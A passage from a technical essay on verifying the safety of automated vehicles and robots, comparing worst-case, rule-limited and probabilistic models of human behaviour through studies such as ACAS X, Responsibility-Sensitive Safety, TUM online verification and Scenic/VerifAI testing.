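The claim that there would be too many false alarms is based more on argument than on measurement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry support it with the example of traffic but don't count the false alarms. Some of the largest published counts of counterexamples from a system that works around people come from aviation, and they don't establish whether the claim is true.

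ACAS X bases its advice on a precomputed table of scores. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first proved which instructions are safe in which positions. An instruction is safe if following it can never bring the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then compared the proven instructions with the table's choice at each of its 648,591,384,375 points. For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points.

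Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false alarms due to worst-case assumptions, but they do not say how many. One cause is that their model of ACAS X assumes the pilot follows the first instruction forever, whereas the real system would often issue a stronger one later. The model gives the intruder less freedom than a real aircraft has, because it flies in a straight line at constant speed. The 2.3% is therefore little evidence of how many false alarms would result from allowing other people a wide range of behaviour.

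The same team came closer to measuring that drawback for the pilot. In a related check that did allow for later instructions, they varied the limits on the pilot's acceleration before and during compliance. With a five-second reaction time, they raised the limit during the delay from almost zero to half the acceleration of gravity and loosened the limit during compliance, and the number of counterexamples rose from 32 million to 899 million. With an immediate reaction, it rose only from 266 million to 399 million. Allowing a wider range of human behaviour can therefore multiply the alarms, although the figures do not separate false alarms from real ones. The team noted that such hard acceleration may be unrealistic.

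Some of the alarms were useful. In one case, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table's advice was not to climb. A pilot who followed it would have levelled off onto a collision course, with a near miss about 20 seconds later. The engineers traced the fault mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table and began to improve them.

That alarm was informative because Jeannin and colleagues counted a point as a counterexample only if the table's instruction failed the safety condition and some other instruction would have passed. This excludes situations with no provably safe instruction and gives the engineers an alternative to consider. A verifier that rejected every controller could not distinguish a careful one from a reckless one. The comparison works less well at the kerb, where the alternative that passes is to drive at walking pace,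 so the same test would flag nearly all ordinary driving.

### Robots that freeze

Roboticists have studied what happens when a machine acts on very cautious predictions. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* defines it as a problem that arises when the surroundings become so complex that the planning program classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

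*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, reports an experiment in a university cafeteria. Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a wheeled robot across 6 m of floor through lunchtime crowds and completed 488 runs with several planning programs. The most cautious program could only drive the robot straight ahead. Every tenth of a second, it predicted where people would be half a second later, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. It then set the fastest speed it calculated to be safe, up to 0.3 m/s.

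This program was always safe, but it stopped entirely when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the same robot by remote control got through denser crowds, although they found anything above 0.4 people per square metre challenging.

Another program could move in any direction but predicted each person's path as though the robot were not there. The robot tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was not precise enough to avoid collisions, so excessive caution made it less safe as well as slower. Trautman and colleagues consider this behaviour a form of the freezing robot problem. An operator had to stop the robot in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for a program that predicted people would help make room.

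These results are only indirect evidence against worst-case models, because both unsuccessful programs predicted people's movements with probabilities instead of calculating everything a person could physically do. Trautman and colleagues blame the assumption that people will not adjust to the robot. A worst-case model allows for people not adjusting, along with many other behaviours, so it should freeze at least as readily, but the cafeteria runs did not test one. The runs do suggest that adding probabilities will not solve the problem by itself.

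### The case for worst-case models

Worst-case models are most useful where people stay far from the vehicle or the vehicle can travel slowly. If a fence on a closed site keeps everyone at least 4 m from the car's path, the car in the kerb example can pass at 10 m/s with a valid proof. A delivery robot that moves at 1 m/s meets the 1.5 m condition without any fence. The engineer still has to justify the figures for the pedestrian's speed and the car's brakes, but does not have to model what people intend.

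Another way to keep a model that allows every behaviour is to prove a weaker property. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify only the part of a system that makes its high-level decisions. Their tool tries every combination of information that this part could receive, whether or not the real world can produce it. The property changes from "nothing bad ever happens" to "the system never believes that something bad happens", so a collision that the program had no means of foreseeing does not violate it. Dennis and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their effects, so it does not establish whether a pedestrian is safe from a car with a faulty camera.

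For public roads, the main defence combines a short look ahead with frequent re-checking. Orzechowski and colleagues require the car to have a proven way to reach a safe state, such as a full stop, at all times:

1. The car starts in a safe state with a fail-safe manoeuvre that the verifier has already approved.
2. Every 0.1 seconds, the planning program proposes to drive on for another 0.1 seconds and then carry out a new fail-safe manoeuvre.
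3. The verifier calculates everywhere that other vehicles could be until that manoeuvre ends. If the proposed path avoids all of those places, the car adopts it.
4. If the path does not avoid them, the program tries a more cautious one. If none passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre approved in the previous round.

The verifier only has to predict movements until the car can stop, which takes 2.25 seconds at 9 m/s with braking at 4 m/s². Gentler braking would be more comfortable but would enlarge the sets of positions that other road users could reach. At 2 m/s², the car would need 4.5 seconds to stop, and the radius of the disc for another vehicle would grow from 25 m to 101 m.

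Re-checking also discards possibilities that did not come about. A pedestrian who could have walked 4 m in the last two seconds but stood still gets a new disc around the same spot. This is not enough for the car at the kerb, because the pedestrian can reach the car's path within a single look-ahead. It was also not enough for the cafeteria robot, which looked only half a second ahead, re-checked ten times a second and moved at no more than 0.3 m/s.

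Orzechowski and colleagues tested their method in simulation, with perfect sensors, at junctions where something blocked the car's view. In one test, a container hid the traffic on a main road that the car was about to join. A version that ignored hidden vehicles approached at full speed, detected another car too late and could not brake in time to avoid a collision. The verified version slowed to about 2.4 m/s, at which point its view was long enough for it to continue if the road was clear. At another junction, the car also slowed significantly before crossing. The researchers consider this appropriate because such junctions usually have at least a stop line, and the real junction has traffic lights. They accept that their approach will make cars more conservative in the first years, but would rather establish safety first and improve comfort and traffic flow later.

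However, stopping is not always safe. A car that stops halfway across another lane may be in more danger than one that keeps going, so the proof has to cover the whole crossing before the car starts to cross.

The simulated cars were also able to make progress because the model excluded some physically possible behaviour. It assumed that hidden vehicles would follow their lanes and exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. On the main road behind the container, where the limit was 14 m/s, a hidden vehicle at the highest permitted speed would cover 35 m in 2.25 seconds. One travelling at twice the limit would cover 63 m, and the proof does not apply to it. Orzechowski and colleagues justify excluding such vehicles by arguing that the automated car would not be at fault in an accident with one.

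## Limiting other road users to reasonable behaviour

Other researchers have developed a general method for excluding behaviour by other road users for which the automated car would not be to blame. They keep the model nondeterministic but allow only acts that are lawful or that a careful driver would expect.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that nobody can promise more than safety when other road users behave reasonably. Writing for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, they describe a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on every side. It cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and a rule against being in that position would keep it parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees, calling it "neither meaningful nor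 possible" to avoid every crash that others could cause.

Human drivers have the same problem and handle it with a legal principle, the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers and ignore unreasonable ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to express this principle mathematically. The alternative was to prove safety through test driving, but showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again.

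### A safe following distance

The result is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five rules of thumb, which tell a driver not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where the view is limited, and to avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for the shortest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

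d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½a<sub>max,accel</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>max,accel</sub>)² / (2a<sub>min,brake</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2a<sub>max,brake</sub>)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
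- a<sub>max,accel</sub> is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- a<sub>min,brake</sub> is the least braking that the rear car then applies.
- a<sub>max,brake</sub> is the hardest braking that the front car is assumed to be capable of.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it covers 21 m during the response time, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 m to stop, for a total of 81.5 m. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 m before it stops, so the safe gap is 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

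Only the last term depends on what the other driver does:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| No limit (it stops instantly) | 81.5 m |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The rear car's own braking matters just as much. If it could guarantee braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap would shrink from 56.5 m to 36.3 m. Engineers can measure their own car's brakes, but they know nothing certain about the brakes of the car ahead or the driver's reasons for using them.

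RSS turns the formula into a driving policy with a rule called the proper response. A situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d<sub>min</sub>. During the response time, the rear car may still accelerate within its limit. After that, it must brake at a<sub>min,brake</sub> or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off while the gap is too short.

The proof that the car never hits the one ahead works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and a collision can happen only after the gap has become dangerous. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the proper response to succeed. The response ends in a safe gap or a standstill, and the same reasoning applies from there. A car with several neighbours can work out the response to each one separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration.

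Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the basic rules precisely enough for a computer and found some inconsistencies. For example, the original formula assumes that the other car's exact current speed is known, although sensors report it with a delay. They also pointed out that a proof must show both that cars obeying a policy are never to blame and that every accident has at least one party to blame. Otherwise, a policy that blamed nobody would pass.

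At the time, Roohi and colleagues knew of no automatic tool that could even express these problems. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reported a computer-checked proof that the rule for cars travelling one behind the other prevents collisions. The proof used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It needed human guidance, whereas Roohi and colleagues had hoped for automation.

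### Legal safety

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) apply the same idea to whole streets, with reachable sets in place of a distance formula. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as the property that an automated car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Two companion papers explain the method in detail: Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, and Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. In every planning cycle, the software goes through these steps:

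1. It calculates each road user's reachable set for the next few seconds. This is set-based prediction.
2. It removes the positions that a road user could reach only by breaking a rule. Vehicles may not reverse in their lane, for example, or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.
3. It takes the path that the planning program wants to follow and finds the last moment at which the car could still escape from all the remaining positions.
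4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
5. If it finds such a trajectory, the car may follow the intended path up to the branching point. If not, the car keeps to the path and fail-safe trajectory approved in the previous cycle.

The car therefore always has an approved manoeuvre in reserve, as in the scheme of Orzechowski and colleagues. The proof is again by induction, starting with the car at a standstill. The reserve manoeuvre branches off at the last possible moment, so the safety software doesn't interfere earlier than it must.

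According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the simplified vehicles and pedestrians in the calculation can move more freely than real ones, so the prediction includes every real movement as long as people obey the traffic regulations. The resulting environment model over-approximates what road users can physically do but under-approximates how they behave, because it can miss movements that break the regulations.

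### Tests on a track and a commuter route

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW test car, using foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles. For some experiments, they wrote a deliberately bad planning program that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a dummy car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just in front of the dummy. None of the experiments ended in a collision. When Pek, Manzinger and colleagues replayed critical situations recorded in city traffic, the car also executed only safe trajectories, even with a planning program that did not take other road users into account.

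A car that never moved would do equally well in such tests, so Pek and Althoff also measured how often the software would intervene in ordinary driving. In March 2019, a human driver made four trips through afternoon traffic on a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The researchers ran the software on recordings of these trips and treated the driver's steering, braking and acceleration as the intended path.

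In the trip with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and could not verify 101 of them (1.64%). Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Cause of the intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| *Justified* | *47* |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 |
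| *Unjustified* | *54* |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 |
| Numerical failure in the planning software | 14 |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 |

More than half of the alarms were false, but false alarms made up only 0.87% of all checks, or roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute trip. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Such brief braking is much better than having to pass people at walking pace. However, these figures are estimates from recordings in which the software did not control the brakes, so drivers behind never had to respond to its braking.

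### Two planning programs from 2025

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use set-based prediction to supervise a large language model. The language model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane". The verifier goes down the list until it finds an action that it can prove safe, and orders a fail-safe manoeuvre if there is none. Lin and colleagues compared this with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, on a simulated motorway with three combinations of lanes and traffic density. Each program made 30 runs per combination, and the ranges in this table cover all three:

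| Program | Runs without a collision | Mean distance in completed runs | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | 95–117 m | – |
| SANDRA, predicting only the most likely movements | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 7% |
| SANDRA, with set-based prediction | 100% | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules also imposed on its own car | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

Set-based prediction eliminated the collisions and, except in the denser traffic, barely reduced the distance the automated car travelled. Imposing traffic rules on the automated car itself made it much slower, mainly because most runs began with the cars closer together than the safe-distance rule permits, so it first had to brake. The other cars followed a standard formula for simulated drivers, so the results don't show whether set-based prediction would also prevent collisions with reckless drivers.

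In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replace fixed limits with ones learned on the road. Their program starts with a limit of 0.2 m/s² on how hard each nearby driver will accelerate or brake, and a tighter limit sideways, which they describe as a deliberate under-approximation. Whenever a driver exceeds the current limits, the program widens them to include the new behaviour and recalculates that driver's reachable set. It plans two paths that share their first few steps, one for normal progress and one that avoids the whole reachable set.

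Yang and colleagues tested the program in a simulation based on recorded motorway traffic. It had no collisions and averaged 19.31 m/s. A version that assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² from the start also had no collisions, but averaged 15.75 m/s. A version that relied on a single predicted path for each car averaged 19.86 m/s and collided in 27.27% of runs, which would fit 3 crashes in 11. The learned limits recovered most of the speed lost under the fixed assumption, but the closest approach to another car fell from 6.53 m to 1.48 m.

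The guarantee holds only while other drivers stay within the limits the program has learned so far. A driver who follows calmly for ten minutes and then brakes hard for the first time exceeds them, and the program widens its limits only after the braking has begun. Starting with worst-case limits could cover such a driver, as Yang and colleagues note, but the car would then drive more slowly again.

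### Who chooses the numbers

These studies differ widely in the worst-case behaviour they assume for other vehicles. The largest acceleration they allow is 3 m/s² in the cautious version by Yang and colleagues, 5 m/s² for Pek and Althoff, 8 m/s² in the earlier framework by Pek and colleagues and 12 m/s² for Lin and colleagues. Over two seconds, the radius of the disc that another vehicle could reach therefore ranges from 6 m to 24 m. The 3 m/s² limit falls short of a worst case, since Yang and colleagues let their own car brake at 5 m/s².

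Both papers by Pek and Althoff limit pedestrians to an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². With that limit, the pedestrian in the kerb example would take 2.2 seconds instead of 0.75 to reach the car's path. That change alone means a car that would otherwise fail verification could be verified as safe to drive past at 10 m/s. But the limit looks too low, because a person accelerating at that rate would take 2.3 seconds to reach an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, and most people reach it in a step or two.

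The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to standardise these choices. According to *WG*, the web page of the IEEE working group responsible, the standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in certain traffic scenarios. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety model, and the standard describes ways to check whether a model takes them into account. An amendment, 2846a-2025, has almost the same scope, and the page lists it as complete but awaiting publication.

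A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, is a recommended practice that explains how developers and testers of automated vehicles can identify the relevant scenarios and assumptions, update them as a situation unfolds, and choose values or ranges that suit a given performance target. The standard specifies which kinds of behaviour a model has to consider, but developers still appear to choose the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulation to set them, because each value determines what a driver, human or robotic, is entitled to expect of everyone else. Neither IEEE document guarantees that a vehicle is safe, and the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction.

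### When people break the rules

The excluded behaviour still happens on real roads. Let L be the set of runs in which everyone else keeps to the assumptions. A proof against a rule-limited model establishes that

Runs(S, R) ∩ L ⊆ Φ

where R is the real environment, as before. Runs outside L can end in any way at all. If a collision does occur, it follows that somebody else broke an assumption, so the theorem is mainly about blame. As Roohi and colleagues put it, a car that drives responsibly may still be in an accident but will never be blamed for one.

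Even RSS's guarantee that a car will not be to blame for a crash depends on the chosen numbers. Suppose a car follows at the RSS distance of 56.5 m and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. In the worst case that RSS permits, the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s. Braking that hard violates the model's assumption but is not necessarily illegal, and a court could well find the rear car at fault. German traffic regulations, which Lin and colleagues translate into logic for their verifier, generally require drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

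Road users break the assumed limits on their behaviour often enough to matter. Lin and colleagues left out traffic rules when testing their program on recordings of city traffic, because earlier work had shown that many of the recorded drivers broke them. On the route to Munich, the most common reason for a justified intervention was that the test driver was following too closely.

Each further rule added to the model would remove some false alarms, but the verifier would then ignore the danger from drivers who break that rule. The 33 false alarms caused by missing right-of-way rules are an example. The model let other drivers take priority that they did not have, for instance by turning left across the path of the test car. Adding the rules would remove those alarms, but the verifier would no longer account for drivers who fail to give way, and mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car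 accidents in Germany in 2019. The rules cannot exclude only the harmless cases, because harmless and dangerous cases both begin with a driver who is physically able to turn.

### How the proponents reply

Pek and Althoff object that RSS assumes other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their method also assumes lawful behaviour at first, but it checks this assumption during operation. If a vehicle breaks a rule, the software stops applying that rule to it and expands its predicted positions to include those the rule had excluded. For example, once a car has strayed into the wrong lane, the software no longer assumes that the car will stay out of that lane.

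This protects against people who misbehave visibly and early, but much less against a first offence at close range. If two cars approach each other, each travelling at 14 m/s, and one crosses the centre line when they are 20 m apart, they meet in 0.7 seconds. The test car in Munich needs 0.3 seconds of that before its brakes or steering respond. In such cases, Pek and Althoff settle for establishing fault, noting that the software can at least demonstrate that the other driver broke the rules. That evidence is useful to manufacturers, insurers and courts, but it doesn't protect the people in the cars.

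RSS's fifth rule requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if someone else would be to blame. In the braking example, a car that did not accelerate during its response time would need only 70 m to stop, which would leave it 6.5 m behind the car in front despite the broken assumption. Much of the protection against rule-breakers comes from such unused margins and from evasive action, which the proof does not include.

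Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no accidents if every road user followed RSS, a state they call utopia. Replacing human drivers with automated cars would bring traffic closer to this state, but pedestrians will still step off kerbs. Someone has to decide how quick a step the car must be ready for. Any sensible answer depends on how often people step that quickly, and a list of permitted acts does not include this information.

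## Replacing "anything may happen" with probabilities

A probabilistic model includes rare acts and gives each a probability. The engineer can then require that the probability of a collision stay below a stated limit, rather than that no run end in a collision. Under this requirement, a verifier can approve a car that passes people at normal speed if they step into the road rarely enough.

### Markov decision processes

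The usual model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a set of actions available in each state. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the current state and action, not on how the run reached that state. If every state has just one action, the model is a Markov chain.

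Where there are no statistics, an engineer can keep the model nondeterministic by using free choices. A model of the kerb scene could use recordings to estimate the probability that a pedestrian steps out, but leave open whether a parked van blocks the camera's view. The verifier then calculates the highest probability of a collision over all the ways of making the free choices.

The requirement tolerates rare collisions, so a single bad run no longer refutes it. A counterexample now consists of one way of making the free choices and a set of bad runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

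### Ranges instead of exact numbers

Engineers can only estimate the probabilities, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warned. An interval MDP therefore gives each probability a lower and an upper bound. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) generalised this to the convex MDP, which can restrict the probabilities in other ways. For example, it can allow every combination of probabilities that explains the observed counts well enough. This allows fewer combinations than the corresponding intervals do, because it excludes those in which several estimates are badly wrong at once.

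The verifier assumes the worst about these ranges as well as about the free choices. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the probabilities. For intervals, finding the opponent's best move is simple. Suppose that in each tick of time, a pedestrian at the kerb does one of three things:

| Pedestrian's move | Allowed range | Worst case | Best case |
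|---|---|---|---|
| Steps into the lane | 0.1–0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Stays at the kerb | 90–97% | 97% | 91.9% |
| Walks away for good | 2–8% | 2.6% | 8% |

To find the worst case, the verifier first assigns each move its lower bound. These add up to 92.1%, which leaves 7.9 percentage points to assign. Stepping into the lane is the worst outcome, so it gets another 0.3 points, the most its upper bound allows. Staying is the next worst, because the pedestrian might step out later, so it gets 7 points. The last 0.6 points go to walking away.

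With these values, the probability that the pedestrian eventually steps out is 0.4 / (0.4 + 2.6), or 13.3%. Assigning the spare probability in the opposite order gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 8), or 1.2%. The chance of stepping out in one tick was uncertain by a factor of four, but the chance of eventually stepping out is uncertain by a factor of almost eleven.

Larger models need many rounds of this calculation. Puggelli and colleagues proved that computing time grows only polynomially with model size for both interval and convex MDPs. An earlier method for interval MDPs could require building an exponentially larger model first.

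### A thousand passes at the kerb

Now let one step of the model be a whole pass. Suppose the chance that a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to avoid killing them is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 5 in 100,000 per pass. If the chance is p on every pass, the risk of at least one death over 1,000 passes is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>

which is about 1% at the lower end of the range and 4.9% at the upper end. The verifier's answer depends on the limit in the requirement:

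| Highest acceptable risk over 1,000 passes | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | Every value in the range meets the limit |
| 3% | No | Only the lower values in the range meet it |
| 0.5% | No | No value in the range meets it |

The two refusals call for different responses. At 3%, better data might narrow the range enough to turn the answer into a "yes". At 0.5%, the car has to behave differently, for example by driving more slowly.

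With a nondeterministic model, a system fails verification whether the chance of a violation is 5 in 100,000 or one in a trillion, and cutting the risk tenfold doesn't change the result. A probabilistic model distinguishes these risks and measures the improvement, but somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable, and the probabilities need a source.

### Attentive and distracted drivers

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt to get such numbers from people. Volunteers drove four courses in a car simulator while a Kinect camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders. A phone app distracted them with prompts to answer calls or write texts. The researchers collected more than an hour of training data.

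Software sorted the recordings into 150 groups, using 50 types of road ahead and three types of posture for each. Within a group, the drivers' steering over the next 1.2 seconds produced a set of possible paths for a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. The shares of those paths that ended in the left lane, in the right lane or off the road became the probabilities for one step of the model. The team then joined such steps to cover a stretch of road with a right turn followed by a left turn.

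The result was a convex Markov chain, with uncertain probabilities but no free choices. It modelled the human driver, with no automated controller to verify. Sadigh and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest probability of each of four outcomes: leaving the road, reaching the end without swerving, reaching it without leaving the right lane, and reaching it without braking. They did this for attentive and distracted driving, with and without an obstacle before the first turn.

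For the three drivers whose results Sadigh and colleagues reported, the obstacle raised the probability of leaving the road. Distraction raised it too, by an amount that varied from driver to driver. The model also reflected individual habits, as one driver often ended up in the left lane and another hardly braked. Treating the estimated probabilities as exact gave much lower risks than allowing for uncertainty, whether with intervals or with a set based on observed counts. Sadigh and colleagues thought the exact probabilities might be too optimistic and the intervals might be too pessimistic, and they preferred the set.

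The ranges get narrower as the "confidence level" (CL) rises, so they are not confidence intervals in the usual sense, which get wider. For an observed share p<sub>0</sub>, the range runs from CL × p<sub>0</sub> to (2 − CL) × p<sub>0</sub>. If 20% of paths leave the road, a level of 95% gives a range of 19–21%, and a level of 60% gives 12–28%.

The range also doesn't depend on the amount of data. It is 19–21% whether 2 of 10 paths left the road or 200 of 1,000. A conventional 95% interval would be about 3% to 56% in the first case and 18% to 23% in the second. The calculated risks are correct for the chosen ranges, but the drivers' true probabilities may lie outside them. The study also did not compare its predictions with new drives.

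### Scenic and VerifAI

Writing a street scene as a list of states and transitions is laborious. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes in terms of objects, positions and probabilities. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. The 16-line program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm and makes it rain in a third of the scenes, with suitable clouds. It places the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline and turns it by up to 30 degrees.

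VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that tests a system on such scenes:

1. It draws a scene from the Scenic program.
2. A simulator runs the system in that scene.
3. VerifAI checks the run against the property and calculates a score for how close it came to a violation.
4. It saves the result in a table. Some of its search methods use earlier scores to choose scenes that are more likely to fail.

VerifAI only searches for counterexamples, so it cannot prove a system safe, but engineers can learn from the failures it finds. In earlier work on TaxiNet, researchers traced the causes of failures they found with VerifAI and retrained the network on new simulated images, which eliminated several of the failures.

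The probabilities in a Scenic program may be estimates of how often something happens in the world, or they may just spread the tests over a range of conditions. Only the estimates can support a statement about risk.

### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether failures found with VerifAI also happen to a real car. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. Their car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software.

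In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then carries on. The Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7–15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4–7 m) and how long they hesitated (1–3 seconds). The property required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the property. This is not an estimate of risk, because the program drew the three values evenly from their ranges, and real pedestrians may rarely walk like that. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a motorised dummy:

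| Result in the simulator | Cases | Runs on the track | Runs that violated the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked at first, then kept inching forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. The software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In most of the remaining violations, it switched between giving way and trying to go first.

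The 62.5% is a rare measurement of how many reported failures are real, but it comes from only eight runs of two cases. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 91%. Both cases failed at least twice in four runs, so neither was spurious in the sense that the failure could not happen. But the case that led to the collision also produced a run in which the car stayed more than 6 m away, so a counterexample of this kind describes a situation in which the car sometimes fails.

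The experimenters programmed the dummy's movements, so the track test shows how the car responds to a hesitant pedestrian but not how often people hesitate that way.

The simulation was too inaccurate to replace track tests. When Fremont and colleagues fed recorded track conditions back into the simulator, the car's real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on a scale that measures the worst mismatch in metres or seconds. Repeated simulations of the same test differed by 1 to 4. They concluded that the mismatch between simulation and reality was too large for a guarantee proved in the simulator to carry over to the road.

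### Traffic models that reproduce crash rates

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) points out that an accident rate estimated from simulation is accurate only if the simulated behaviour has the same distribution as real behaviour. In particular, simulated road users have to do dangerous things as often as real ones. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because recordings contain very few crashes.

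*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error to simulated traffic. It fits a model of ordinary driving to recorded data, then gives each simulated vehicle a small probability, at every moment, of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. It adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches crash records, assuming that small changes in an error's frequency change the crash rate in proportion.

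Even then, crashes are too rare to simulate efficiently, so the team uses importance sampling. Suppose pedestrians step out dangerously on 3 passes in 100,000. A simulator can raise this to 3 in 100 and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still right on average, and it takes far fewer runs than simulating at the original rate. But if the assumed 3 in 100,000 is ten times too low, the estimated risk will also be ten times too low.

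The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Since the method tunes the simulated drivers' errors to crash records, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. A better test would be to predict crash rates in a city whose data wasn't used for tuning.

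In the same simulated traffic, the open-source driving program Autoware had about 3 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Under a nondeterministic model, both Autoware and the average human driver would have failed verification. If the traffic model were off by a factor of two or three, Autoware would still be far less safe than a human driver, but an error of that size could easily reverse a comparison between a human driver and a system that is nearly as safe.

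The team also ran Autoware through 14 predefined tests and left out cases in which no car could have avoided the collision. Autoware passed six. It never hit pedestrians at marked crossings, but collided in 79% of the tests in which they crossed elsewhere.

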